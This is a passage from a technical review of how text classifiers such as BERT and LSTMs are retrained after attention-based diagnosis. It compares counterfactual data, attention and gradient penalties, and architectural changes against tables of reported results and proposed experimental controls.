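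Adding the revisions to the 1,700 original pairs improved accuracy, but the 8,300 ordinary pairs did just as well. Without that second comparison, a researcher would have credited the counterfactual edits with an improvement that any extra data could have produced. Huang and colleagues say the likely reason is variety. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the set with revisions, because a minimal edit repeats most of the original text.

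Training on the revisions also hurt RoBERTa's performance on one test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without changing the correct label. RoBERTa did worse on this test than after training on either of the other sets, including the much smaller one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened a link between negation words and the label "contradiction".

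Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how an edit can make a classifier ignore good evidence. Suppose a review's adjectives and its final verdict each have an average value of +1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones, and the director's name follows the same pattern by coincidence. An editor who turns a positive review into a negative one by changing only the adjectives moves them to −1 but leaves the verdict and the name at +1. If editors do this to every review, in both directions, then in the original and edited reviews together, half of the negative texts have a verdict of −1 and half have a verdict of +1. The verdict now averages 0 in negative texts and, for the same reason, in positive ones. The same is true of the name, so the classifier learns to ignore both.

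Joshi and He proved a version of this for a linear model. They divide the features that matter to the task into an edited part with mean vector $\mu_{r1}$ and an unedited part, and scale them so that the squared length of the whole mean vector is 1. Training on the edited data gives a larger error on new data than training on the original data if

$$\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

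Here the error is the distance from an ideal model that uses all the features that matter and no shortcuts. In this simplified setting, the edits make the classifier worse unless editors change features that carry more than about three-quarters of the real signal. That figure depends on assumptions about the strength of the shortcut and the noise, so it doesn't carry over to a real classifier, though the mechanism may well do so.

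Joshi and He's experiments with RoBERTa show the effect in real data. They sorted the revised inference pairs by type of edit and trained the model on 1,400 texts at a time, half originals and half their revisions. After training on edits that only inserted words, accuracy was 79.3% on new edits of that type, but 67.8% on edits that replaced single words and 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. Training on 1,400 ordinary pairs gave 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% on the same three tests. Broader edits, which replaced whole phrases, transferred better. When they kept the size of the training set fixed and included more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI increased.

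New examples built around a diagnosed word can be too narrow. If every new negative review of a Spielberg film says "didn't do it for me", the classifier may stop relying on his name but also learn less from "tedious" or from a low star rating. A narrow diagnosis makes this more likely, because there is one obvious edit to make for the diagnosed word.

### Counterfactual examples written by language models

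Language models now make such edits much cheaper. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, published in December 2025, built a set around suspicious word pairs in SNLI, the inference dataset that the earlier studies also used. He found the pairs from word counts alone, with a variant of the score that Ren and Xiong based on attention. For a word pair $w$ and a label $l$, it is

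$$\log(\mathrm{count}(w,l)) \cdot \log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}$$

The phrase "nobody is" ranked highest for "contradiction". It occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always with that label. The score can be computed without a heatmap or a trained classifier. Like attention, it does not distinguish shortcuts from words that matter to the task, and it measures correlations in the data whether or not the classifier has learned them.

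Román Jaimes then had GPT-5 mini rewrite the premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis, which contains the suspicious words, stayed the same. The Spielberg reviews need the same kind of edit, one that keeps the name and reverses the opinion. Two language models checked every rewrite, and he kept only those that both approved. "Nobody is" then appeared equally often with two conflicting labels.

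He fine-tuned two copies of ELECTRA-Small, a compact encoder. He trained one only on the suspicious pairs and their rewrites, and the other on the same texts mixed with an equal number of random training pairs, which he replaced at every pass. Consistency in the table is the share of test examples for which the model labels both the original and the rewritten version correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs | Consistency |
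|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the new set only | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the new set mixed with original data | 88.4 | 81.0 |

Training only on the new set lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.3 points, which Román Jaimes attributes to forgetting. Mixing in original data reduced the loss to 1.0 point without lowering consistency. Another possible reason for the loss is that the model predicts "neutral" too rarely, because only one pair in six in the new set has that label, compared with one in three in SNLI. The mixed set is closer to the original proportions.

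The gain in consistency is large, and it was measured on 468 pairs from validation data. But the same procedure produced the training and test rewrites, from largely the same suspicious word pairs, so the model may have learned something about how GPT-5 mini edits a premise. Román Jaimes doesn't report testing the model on another dataset such as MNLI, where the crowdsourced counterfactuals had shown no advantage. He also didn't train a copy on rewrites built around random word pairs, which would have shown whether finding the suspicious ones was worth the effort.

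### Controls that would isolate the value of a diagnosis

None of these experiments shows that a correct diagnosis from attention weights reduced errors. To test this, a developer could train several versions of the classifier that differ only in the examples added. The first version should get no new examples, the others should all get the same number, and each should be trained with several random seeds.

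| Examples added | What a comparison with the diagnosed set would show |
|---|---|
| None, only a new random seed | How many errors disappear through retraining alone |
| Ordinary labelled texts, chosen at random | Whether the gain is due to having more data |
| Examples built in the same way around random words | Whether it matters which words the examples contain |
| Examples built around words chosen by another attribution method | Whether attention is a good way to choose them |
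| Examples built for the rival diagnosis | Whether this explanation of the error is the better one |

People often don't compare the retrained classifier with a copy trained on the original examples with only a new random seed. Suppose two runs that differ only in their seed each make 100 errors, and 70 of those errors are the same. The second run "corrects" 30% of the first run's errors, even though the training hasn't improved. If retraining on new examples fixes 30% of the diagnosed errors, that result alone is therefore little evidence that the examples helped.

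For the comparison with random texts, *CORE* (2022), a study of machine-made counterfactuals, is a good example to follow. It added the same number of examples with every method, and one of its baselines was simply more training examples from the same domain. Comparisons with random words are rarer, but the paper on MASKER, a method covered in the next section, includes one. The random words should be about as frequent as the diagnosed words and equally tied to a label, or the diagnosed words will beat them too easily. The leave-one-out test is the natural choice for the other attribution method, because the main argument for attention is that it takes less compute.

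A classifier can memorise the errors that a developer used to build the new examples, so success on those errors doesn't show that the retraining worked. It is better to divide the known errors at random before looking at any heatmap, and use one half for diagnosis and the other for testing. For the Spielberg case, the test should include negative and positive reviews of his films, and reviews that mention directors who were not in the new examples. People who haven't seen the training examples should write or select these texts, so that the classifier can't pass by recognising a template.

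Finally, the developer has to count the texts that the classifier used to get right and now gets wrong. If retraining corrects $b$ test texts and breaks $c$, the net gain is $b - c$, and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}$. ATMIX's net gain on SST-2 was 13 sentences. If a single run had corrected 40 sentences and broken 27, the standard error would be about 8, and the gain could easily be luck. If it had corrected 15 and broken 2, the standard error would be about 4, and the same gain would be fairly convincing. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases or show which texts got worse. After a repair aimed at "Spielberg", the developer should first check the positive reviews of his films.

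## Retraining with penalties on attention or keyword reliance

A developer can retrain a classifier without new examples by adding a penalty to the loss that training minimises. Some penalties act on the attention weights and change where attention falls, while others act on the predictions and change which words the label depends on. These effects are easy to confuse, because when a heatmap stops highlighting "Spielberg", the classifier can seem to have stopped using the name even if it still does.

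In the small recurrent classifier described earlier, "Spielberg" had a weight of 0.22 and contributed +0.88 to the log-odds. If a penalty lowered the weight to 0.02, the contribution would fall to +0.08. But the network could restore the missing +0.80 by learning to copy the name into the hidden state at "is" and moving the other 0.20 of the weight there. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately trained networks to hide their use of certain words, but an attention penalty could have the same effect by accident.

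The heatmap therefore doesn't reliably show whether a penalty worked. If swapping "Spielberg" for "Scott" still changes the log-odds by 1.3 after retraining, the classifier still depends on the name.

### Masking keywords and masking context

In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) apply a penalty to the classifier's predictions. They argue that fine-tuned classifiers rely too heavily on a few keywords. For example, a classifier that learned the topic "Apple" from company news might assign it to a sentence about eating an apple.

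Their method first fine-tunes an ordinary classifier and uses its attention weights to score every word in the training corpus:

$$s(t) = \sum_{x} \frac{1}{n_{t,x}} \sum_{i:\,t_i = t} \frac{a_i}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

For each text $x$ that contains the word $t$, the formula divides the attention weights by the norm of the text's weight vector, $\lVert a \rVert$, then averages them over the word's $n_{t,x}$ occurrences. The word's score is the sum of these averages over all texts. The highest-scoring words become the keywords. The number of keywords is ten times the number of labels, so a two-label sentiment classifier has 20.

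The keywords are chosen from the whole corpus, not from the classifier's errors. Because each word's score is a sum, common words tend to score higher. If "Spielberg" averages 0.5 attention in 40 reviews, it scores 20, while a word that averages 0.05 in 3,000 reviews scores 150. A name that causes a few errors could easily be left off the list.

MASKER then trains the classifier with two extra losses. The first masks each keyword with a probability of 0.5 and makes the model reconstruct the missing words from the rest of the text. Moon and colleagues report that training on the masked texts without reconstruction worked less well. The second loss keeps the keywords and masks each of the other words with a probability of 0.9. It penalises any confident prediction on what remains:

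$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(U \parallel f(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here $f(\hat{x})$ is the classifier's output for the text with its context removed, and $U$ gives every label the same probability. With two labels, the penalty is 0.51 if the classifier gives one label a probability of 0.9, 0.02 if it gives 0.6, and 0 if it gives 0.5.

If "Spielberg" and "great" were both keywords, the Spielberg sentence would keep those two words and, on average, 1.6 of the other 16. Training would push the prediction for this fragment towards 50:50. The loss treats "great" the same as the name, so it doesn't separate words that matter to the task from shortcuts. Moon and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the penalty applies only to unrealistic fragments, and the classifier can still use both words in a complete text.

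### How much the choice of keywords mattered

Moon and colleagues first tested whether the classifier could detect texts that belonged to none of its classes. They trained BERT on reviews from a quarter of the 50 product categories in an Amazon dataset and treated the other categories as out-of-distribution data. They used the classifier's highest label score as its confidence. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random text from a known category gets a higher confidence than a random text from an unknown one. Guessing gives 50%, and BERT without either penalty reached 80.6%.

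| Keywords | Reconstruction only | Context penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.5 | 81.5 | – |
| Frequency-based | 81.3 | 82.5 | – |
| Attention-based | 83.3 | 82.6 | 85.5 |

The frequency-based keywords are words that are common in one category but rare across the categories. With reconstruction alone, attention-based keywords did 2.0 points better than frequency-based ones, which is more than the variation between the five runs would explain. With the context penalty alone, the two kinds of keywords did almost equally well.

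There is no result for both losses together with random or frequency-based keywords, so we can't say how much of the 4.9-point gain depends on using attention to choose the keywords. With attention-based keywords, the gains from each loss alone add up almost exactly to the gain from both. If the same were true of frequency-based keywords, using both losses with them would reach about 83.3%, and attention would account for a little under half of the 4.9 points.

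A higher AUROC also doesn't mean fewer misclassifications. Accuracy on the known categories rose only from 84.7% to 85.2%, which is within the variation between runs. The tests on sentiment in other domains are closer to a test of error repair. In the table below, each single-loss column shows the better result of the two losses. Fine Food is a set of food reviews.

| Trained on → tested on | No penalty | One loss, random keywords | One loss, attention-based keywords | Both losses, attention-based keywords |
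|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| IMDb → Fine Food | 87.8 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 85.3 | 87.2 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| SST-2 → Fine Food | 84.4 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 89.2 |
| Fine Food → SST-2 | 64.6 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Fine Food → IMDb | 81.3 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 85.6 |

The largest gain was 15.4 points, for a classifier trained on Fine Food reviews and tested on SST-2. Almost none of it came from using attention, since random keywords with a single loss produced 14.9 of those points. When the classifier was trained on Fine Food, random keywords beat attention-based ones on both test sets with either loss alone. The choice of keywords mattered much more when the classifier was trained on SST-2 and tested on Fine Food, where reconstructing random keywords lowered accuracy to 78.0% and reconstructing attention-based ones raised it to 90.1%.

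MASKER's gains look larger because the baseline in the table has a separate yes-or-no output for each label. An ordinary BERT classifier trained on IMDb and tested on Fine Food scored 92.9%, so MASKER's gain over it is 0.7 points instead of 5.8. The gains are also harder to interpret because Moon and colleagues trained BERT for six to eight passes over the data with MASKER, compared with three or four for the ordinary classifier, although they say that all models had converged.

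The classifier's most attended words now include "astonishing", whereas the ordinary BERT attended to words such as "moonlight". The paper presents this as evidence that the classifier changed what it relies on, but it shows only a change in attention. Deleting "moonlight" from the test reviews would have shown whether the predictions had become less dependent on it.

### Training attention to match human rationales

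Attention supervision acts directly on the weights. It adds a penalty that grows as they depart from a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(A \parallel \hat{\alpha})$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}$ is the classifier's attention weights, and $A$ spreads the target weight evenly over the words of a human rationale. If an annotator marks the five words "didn't do it for me" in the Spielberg sentence, each has a target of 0.2 and every other word has a target of 0. The penalty raises the weights on those five words and lowers the others.

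Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, used this loss with an LSTM on two small datasets. In MPQA, drawn largely from news, the classifier judges one entity's opinion of another, with about 2,450 labelled relations for training. In GFBF, it judges whether one entity or event is good or bad for another, with about 700. The table gives accuracy.

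| Use of rationales | MPQA | GFBF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 80.4 |
| Extra task: predict which words are in the rationale | 63.0 | 85.1 |
| Target for attention | 68.7 | 88.7 |

The classifier in the middle row is a useful control because it learns from the same annotations without a target for its attention. On GFBF, it gets more than half of the gain, so much of the benefit there comes from having rationales at all. On MPQA, nearly all of the gain depends on guiding attention. Just 100 rationales added about 2.5 points on tests that also included pairs of entities without any relation.

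Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the new weights were faithful. They masked each word in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced confidence in the predicted label. When the prediction is wrong, that is the most responsible word by the definition used here. They then counted how many words someone would have to check, in order of attention weight, to reach it. Unusually, they give separate figures for errors. These are the averages on GFBF:

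| Rationales used in training | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.46 | 8.71 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 3.24 |
| All | 2.02 | 2.68 |

Without supervision, the words ranked above the most influential one typically held more than 70% of the attention, worse than the 50% expected by chance. After supervision, the most influential word was usually among the three words with the most attention, even for errors. Of all these experiments, this result best supports using attention weights to find the words behind errors, but it may depend on the task. A GFBF rationale averages fewer than two words and is often a single verb such as "hurt", so the word responsible for an error may be that same verb, which the classifier attended to but misinterpreted. The name "Spielberg" would be outside the rationale, so supervision would train the heatmap not to show it.

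On MPQA, supervision raised accuracy by 6.3 points but didn't make the attention weights faithful. Someone following them would have to check about 17 words to find the most influential one, which is worse than checking in random order. Yet people found the supervised heatmaps more convincing in 34.7% of comparisons and the unsupervised ones in only 18.0%, with the rest tied. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer MPQA rationales, which average more than four words, include words the classifier doesn't need. A developer could therefore retrain on rationales, see better accuracy and more convincing heatmaps, and still have no reliable way to find the words behind the remaining errors.

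### Concentrating attention or spreading it out

Rationales are expensive to collect, and some penalties avoid them by rewarding a general pattern of attention. In January 2025, *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* compared three ways of shaping the attention of bidirectional LSTMs. One used human rationales. Another used targets based on a rule of thumb that annotators mostly mark nouns, verbs and adjectives. The third needed no targets and penalised the entropy of the weights:

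$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \hat{\alpha}_i \log_L \hat{\alpha}_i$$

$L$ is the number of words. The penalty is 1 when all words have the same weight and 0 when one word has all the weight. Four words with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.68. Minimising the penalty therefore concentrates attention on fewer words, but the formula does not determine which ones.

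The study measured plausibility and F-score, but not faithfulness. Human rationales made the heatmaps more plausible on all three datasets, which covered hate speech, restaurant reviews and inference between sentences. They also lowered the F-score on the inference task, which the study attributes to annotation instructions that led annotators to leave out words the two sentences shared. The entropy penalty also improved plausibility, but only when it was weak. At a weight of 0.06, the F-score on inference fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. In one example at this weight, the classifier attended to a single word per sentence, "with" in the first and "rug" in the second, neither of which explains the label.

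The rule of thumb was safer for accuracy, but its results varied by task. On restaurant reviews, it made attention more plausible than training on the rationales did. On hate speech, it had little effect, because the same words occur in both hateful and harmless posts. On these two tasks it still relied partly on human annotation, since it weighted each word by how often annotators had marked it.

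Supervision didn't bring the accuracy gains that Zhong and colleagues found. This may be partly because the inference dataset has about 549,000 training pairs, which leaves less for rationales to add. But supervision merely preserved performance on the restaurant dataset, which had only 2,436 training reviews. Attention also became less plausible with more LSTM layers under every method, which is discouraging for BERT, with its 12 layers.

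In 2022, Attanasio and colleagues proposed entropy-based attention regularisation for BERT classifiers that detect hate speech. It uses an entropy term with the opposite sign, which lowers the loss when each token's attention is spread more widely. This is meant to stop the classifier from relying too heavily on particular terms, such as the names of groups that people often insult, without requiring a list of those terms. In the Spielberg sentence, the penalty would tend to lower the weights on both "Spielberg" and "great" and raise those on words such as "of" and "a". It would help if the extra attention made "however" and "didn't" affect the prediction, but it can't target "Spielberg" specifically.

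Moon and colleagues forced the attention weights of ordinary classifiers to be uniform, which harmed both accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar texts. They give no figures for this result, and their penalty differs from Attanasio and colleagues', which only encourages higher entropy. Still, a strong penalty can do damage whether it concentrates attention or spreads it, so its strength needs tuning on data that the classifier hasn't trained on.

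### Targets that the classifier generates itself

Another way to avoid rationales is to derive a separate target for each text from the classifier's own behaviour. Choi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More*, start from a list of words that matter to the task in general, such as an existing sentiment dictionary. Suppose the list contains "crowded" and "quick", and the text is "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick". The initial targets give each of those two words a weight of 0.41 and share the rest among the other nine words.

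The method then adapts the targets to the text. It sets the classifier's attention weight on one listed word to 0, rescales the others, and recomputes the output from the same hidden states. If the probabilities barely change, it reduces the word's score, recalculates the targets with a sharper contrast, and trains again. For example, if "quick" fails this test once and "crowded" passes, their targets become 0.05 and 0.93.

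| Training | SST-2 | IMDb | Hockey or baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention targets | 83.96 | 88.07 | 86.04 |
| Targets from a word list | 85.12 | 89.30 | 87.19 |
| Targets adapted to each text | 85.72 | 90.10 | 89.13 |

These are accuracies for a recurrent network. On the two sentiment datasets, the fixed word list produced more than half of the gain. On the hockey and baseball posts, where the list consisted of names a program had recognised in the texts, adaptation added more. Yet Wiegreffe and Pinter had set this dataset aside because they found that attention made almost no difference to ordinary accuracy on it.

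The adaptation step has a weakness when the classifier is wrong. It keeps the high target of any listed word that changes the output, in either direction. If "quick" causes the classifier to label this negative review positive, removing the attention on it changes the output a lot, so "quick" keeps its target. The task loss still pushes the classifier towards "negative", but the attention penalty pushes it to keep attending to the word that caused the error.

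After this training, shuffling the attention weights changed the output more often than before. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that attention explains the predictions better. The increase is partly a consequence of the method, which trains the classifier to put weight where removing that weight changes the output.

Feng and colleagues, whose examples of neglected words appeared earlier, avoid both the word list and the removal of words. Their method adds random noise to every word's vector and searches for the largest amount that leaves the classifier's result nearly unchanged:

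$$\min_{\sigma}\; \lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde{y} - y \rVert^2 - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma_i$$

Here, $\sigma_i$ is the amount of noise on word $i$, and $\tilde{h}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the hidden state and the output with noise. The last term rewards more noise. A word that tolerates little noise counts as important and gets a higher attention target. The method computes the targets by applying a softmax to $1 - \sigma_i/\max_j \sigma_j$.

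That formula produces rather flat targets. The softmax's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no word's target can be more than 2.7 times another's. In an 18-word sentence, the highest possible target is 0.14, compared with 0.056 for an even split. The penalty may therefore work partly by spreading attention, as an entropy reward does. A comparison with uniform targets would show how much the noise measurements add.

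Accuracy rose on all seven datasets, by an average of 1.45 points for the LSTM (from 82.20 to 83.65) and 0.84 for BERT (from 91.71 to 92.55). On SST-2, BERT gained 0.49 points, or nine more correct answers on the 1,821 test sentences. Feng and colleagues chose the penalty strength and number of training rounds separately for each dataset, from 24 combinations. Some of the small gains may come from that search, since the ordinary classifier had no equivalent settings to tune. Using gradients to set the targets gave the LSTM an average accuracy of only 82.53 and lowered its accuracy on IMDb.

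For BERT, the method averages the attention of every head in every layer into one list of weights and trains the model to make that average match the targets. The average could match even if the head with the most influence on the label changed very little, as long as the other heads changed enough. The accuracy gain therefore doesn't show that the average has become a faithful explanation.

Feng and colleagues show examples of errors that retraining corrected. Attention on "drowsy" increased and the label of that review became correct, as did the labels of two sentences in which the classifier had overlooked "but". The Spielberg sentence would need the same kind of repair if the mishandled reversal caused its error. However, they selected these examples, and they don't report accuracy on all test sentences with "but" or how many correct labels became wrong. The noise search is also designed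 to preserve the classifier's current output, even when that output is wrong. In a misclassified training text, "great" could therefore get a high target because the wrong label depends on it.

### Penalties on outputs and gradients

Other training penalties leave attention out altogether. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, first train BERT and find the three tokens in each text with the highest integrated-gradient scores. They then train a second classifier to give similar outputs with and without those tokens:

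$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(x), p(x')\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the text with the three tokens masked. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Jain and Wallace used to compare attention weights, measures the distance between two sets of label probabilities. A network can't reduce this penalty by moving attention to a neighbouring word, because masking "Spielberg" removes the name before any layer can copy it there.

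The penalty will do harm if the top tokens matter to the task. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a review that calls a film "excellent". A classifier trained to give the same output without that word learns to ignore good evidence. They therefore mask the top tokens more often in texts where reliance on shortcuts seems likely. To identify these texts, they train a small network to predict the label from the three top tokens alone, and the more confident its prediction, the more likely they are to mask the tokens. But "excellent" alone also allows a confident prediction, so this method doesn't reliably protect words that are genuine evidence.

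| Test set | BERT | Always masked | Masked according to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| FEVER, ordinary test | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Symmetric 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| Symmetric 2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| QQP, ordinary test | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

FEVER covers checking claims against evidence, and QQP covers recognising duplicate questions. The gains are substantial on HANS, the Symmetric sets and PAWS, where common shortcuts fail, and performance barely drops on ordinary test data. Most of the gain on HANS and PAWS comes from masking the tokens in every text, while the gain on Symmetric 1 comes entirely from the adjustment for confidence. The experiment doesn't test masking three random tokens, but the results with random keywords in MASKER suggest that this might do fairly well,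 especially on HANS and PAWS, where the shortcut isn't any one word.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of retraining with a pair of sentences much like the Spielberg case. The first sentence is "sweeney we are flying low". The classifier initially gave the pair the wrong label, and the name had the highest word score. After retraining, the label was correct and the scores were more evenly spread. But the scores shown are for the correct label, not the one first chosen, so they don't show that "sweeney" pushed the classifier towards the wrong label. Replacing the name could have tested this.

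If a developer already knows which words are irrelevant, the penalty can target them alone. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, build on a 2017 method by Ross and colleagues called "right for the right reasons". Its main penalty is

$$\lambda\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x) \rVert^2$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for features someone has marked irrelevant and 0 for relevant ones. The term $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. With a mask on "Spielberg" only, the penalty makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes in the name's vector and does not penalize sensitivity to "great".

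A small gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores the name. Let $x$ run from 0 at "Spielberg" to 1 at "Scott", and suppose the log-odds are $0.8 - 1.3x^2$. The slope at 0 is 0, so there is no penalty, yet replacing the name still lowers the log-odds from +0.8 to −0.5. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient in a region around the text:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \rVert$$

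$\xi$ is a change to the masked features, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. In the example, the slope reaches −2.6 at "Scott", so the penalty would detect the dependence if the region extended that far. Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation for a large network. Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by sampling changes at random, by searching for the worst one, or by calculating an upper bound.

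In experiments that included both images and text, they report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods of this type. Masks on 20% of the training examples were enough to reduce shortcut learning effectively. They also found that the quality of the masks mattered more than their number. For a text classifier, this makes an accurate diagnosis important, because the diagnosis determines which words the masks cover.

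## Changing the model's architecture or weights after a diagnosis

Besides adding new examples or penalties to training, a developer can change the network itself by building it so that its attention weights are a better guide to individual words, switching off or editing parts of a trained model, or redesigning the attention computation. Such a change may correct labels or make heatmaps more faithful without doing both, so each effect needs its own test.

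### Keeping a word recognisable in its hidden state

In a recurrent classifier, the attention weight on a word such as "Spielberg" applies to a hidden state that may contain little information about that word. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) traces this to the training task. The loss depends only on how well the network predicts the correct label, so training doesn't push the network to keep information about each word in the hidden state at that word. The state can lose the word's identity and hold evidence from elsewhere in the text instead.

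Their remedy gives the network a second objective at the level of words. One version, called tying, penalises the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the word's own vector $x_t$, which the recurrent network receives as input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other version masks 15% of the words and trains the network to predict each masked word from the hidden state at its position, as in BERT's original training.

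Tutek and Šnajder then repeated the tampering tests from the debate between Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter. They replaced the learned attention weights with equal or shuffled ones and measured F1, here in per cent:

| Dataset | Training | Learned weights | Equal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Ordinary | 84.2 | 81.4 | 79.2 |
| SST | Tying | 83.5 | 76.5 | 65.5 |
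| SST | Masked words | 82.8 | 76.9 | 67.2 |
| IMDb | Ordinary | 88.3 | 78.3 | 74.9 |
| IMDb | Tying | 87.1 | 30.9 | 43.8 |
| IMDb | Masked words | 87.5 | 64.7 | 61.0 |

With either objective, the output depended much more on the attention weights. $s_t$, the log-odds that the classifier would output if all its attention were on position $t$, explains why. In the ordinary SST network, a single hidden state gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.71, so most positions already contained the prediction and it hardly mattered which one got the weight. Tying lowered this probability to 0.59, close to the 0.5 of a neutral word. Appending each word's vector to its hidden state had little effect on SST, which suggests that making the word available isn't enough if the network can still copy the prediction to every position.

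These results make it more plausible that a highly weighted position influenced the output through its own word. But Tutek and Šnajder did not delete the words themselves, and they warn that the method is not foolproof. Its effect may also weaken in deeper networks. In preliminary runs on IMDb, setting the attention weights equal lowered the tied network's F1 by 56.2 points with one recurrent layer but only 7.6 with three, although the masked-word version did not show this weakening with depth.

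Neither objective reduced errors. F1 was slightly lower than with ordinary training in most settings, including all those in the table. In one of Tutek and Šnajder's examples, every version of the network gave a negative label to a sentence about people who like "difficult" films. They attribute this to the word "difficult" alone and suggest that the network can't handle simple nuances. A more faithful heatmap could help someone find that word, but they would still have to fix the network.

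### Giving every word a score of its own

A different approach leaves the hidden states alone and adds information about the word without its context. Chrysostomou and Aletras, in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, call it task-scaling. The classifier learns a score $r_w$ for each word $w$ in the vocabulary, and the score multiplies the hidden state along with the attention weight:

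$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, r_{w_t}\, h_t$$

In the simplest variant, the model learns one number per word and multiplies the word's input vector by it. The word's score, $r_w$, is the sum of the resulting vector's entries, so "Spielberg" has the same score in every review, although its attention weight still varies with the context.

For the small two-label classifier used earlier, position $t$ now contributes $\alpha_t r_{w_t} s_t$ to the log-odds, so a heatmap of $\alpha_t$ alone leaves out two factors instead of one. If "great" has a weight $\alpha_t$ of 0.31 and a score $r_{w_t}$ of 0.5, and "Spielberg" has a weight of 0.22 and a score of 2, their hidden states are multiplied by 0.155 and 0.44, and the raw weights rank these multipliers in the wrong order. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the log-odds with respect to that weight avoids this, because the gradient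 is $r_{w_t} s_t$.

The 2021 results fit this account. The table gives averages over five datasets and five kinds of network, using dot-product attention and the simplest variant.

| Ranking of the words | Test | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Labels changed by removing the top word | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Attention × gradient | Labels changed by removing the top word | 8.2% | 11.8% |
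| Attention | Share of words removed before the label changed | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Attention × gradient | Share of words removed before the label changed | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Raw attention became worse at finding the single most influential word, although fewer words had to be removed overall to change a label. Attention multiplied by its gradient improved on both tests. In the long hospital notes on anemia, removing words in the order given by this product changed the label after an average of 44 removals, down from 220.

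Some of the improvement may come from a change in the classifier rather than a better ranking, since labels may flip more easily in the network with the scores than in the one without. Chrysostomou and Aletras also found that rankings which don't use attention, such as integrated gradients, usually needed fewer removals to flip a label once the network had the scores. Comparing the two networks when words are removed at random would help separate the two effects.

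F1 stayed about the same. On SST, for example, it rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for the LSTM and fell from 0.91 to 0.89 for BERT. The design may even help the network use a shortcut, because a fixed score for "Spielberg" lets it count the name the same way whatever the review says, but the experiments don't test this. They also don't show that BERT's own heads became easier to interpret, since the attention tested is an extra layer on top of BERT's final vectors.

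### Weights of exactly zero

A softmax gives every word some weight, so a heatmap never rules a word out completely. Sparse attention replaces the softmax with a function that can output exact zeros. One such function, sparsemax, takes the scores $z$ and finds the closest set of weights $p$ that are not negative and sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p}\, \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so a heatmap would show two words instead of three.

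The shorter list is useful only if the remaining hidden states represent their own words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* tested this in 2021 on IMDb, SST and the hockey and baseball posts. It measured how evenly each hidden state's sensitivity was spread over the text's words, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). For LSTMs on IMDb, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. For transformers on SST, it fell from 0.73 with softmax to 0.63 with sparsemax, which still means that many words influenced each state.

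Sparser attention also agreed less well with gradient and leave-one-out scores on IMDb. The proposed explanation is that a network forced to use few hidden states packs information from more words into them. "Spielberg" could then have a weight of 0 even if the name contributed to the error. However, the paper also cites 2020 work by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity made attention more useful as an explanation.

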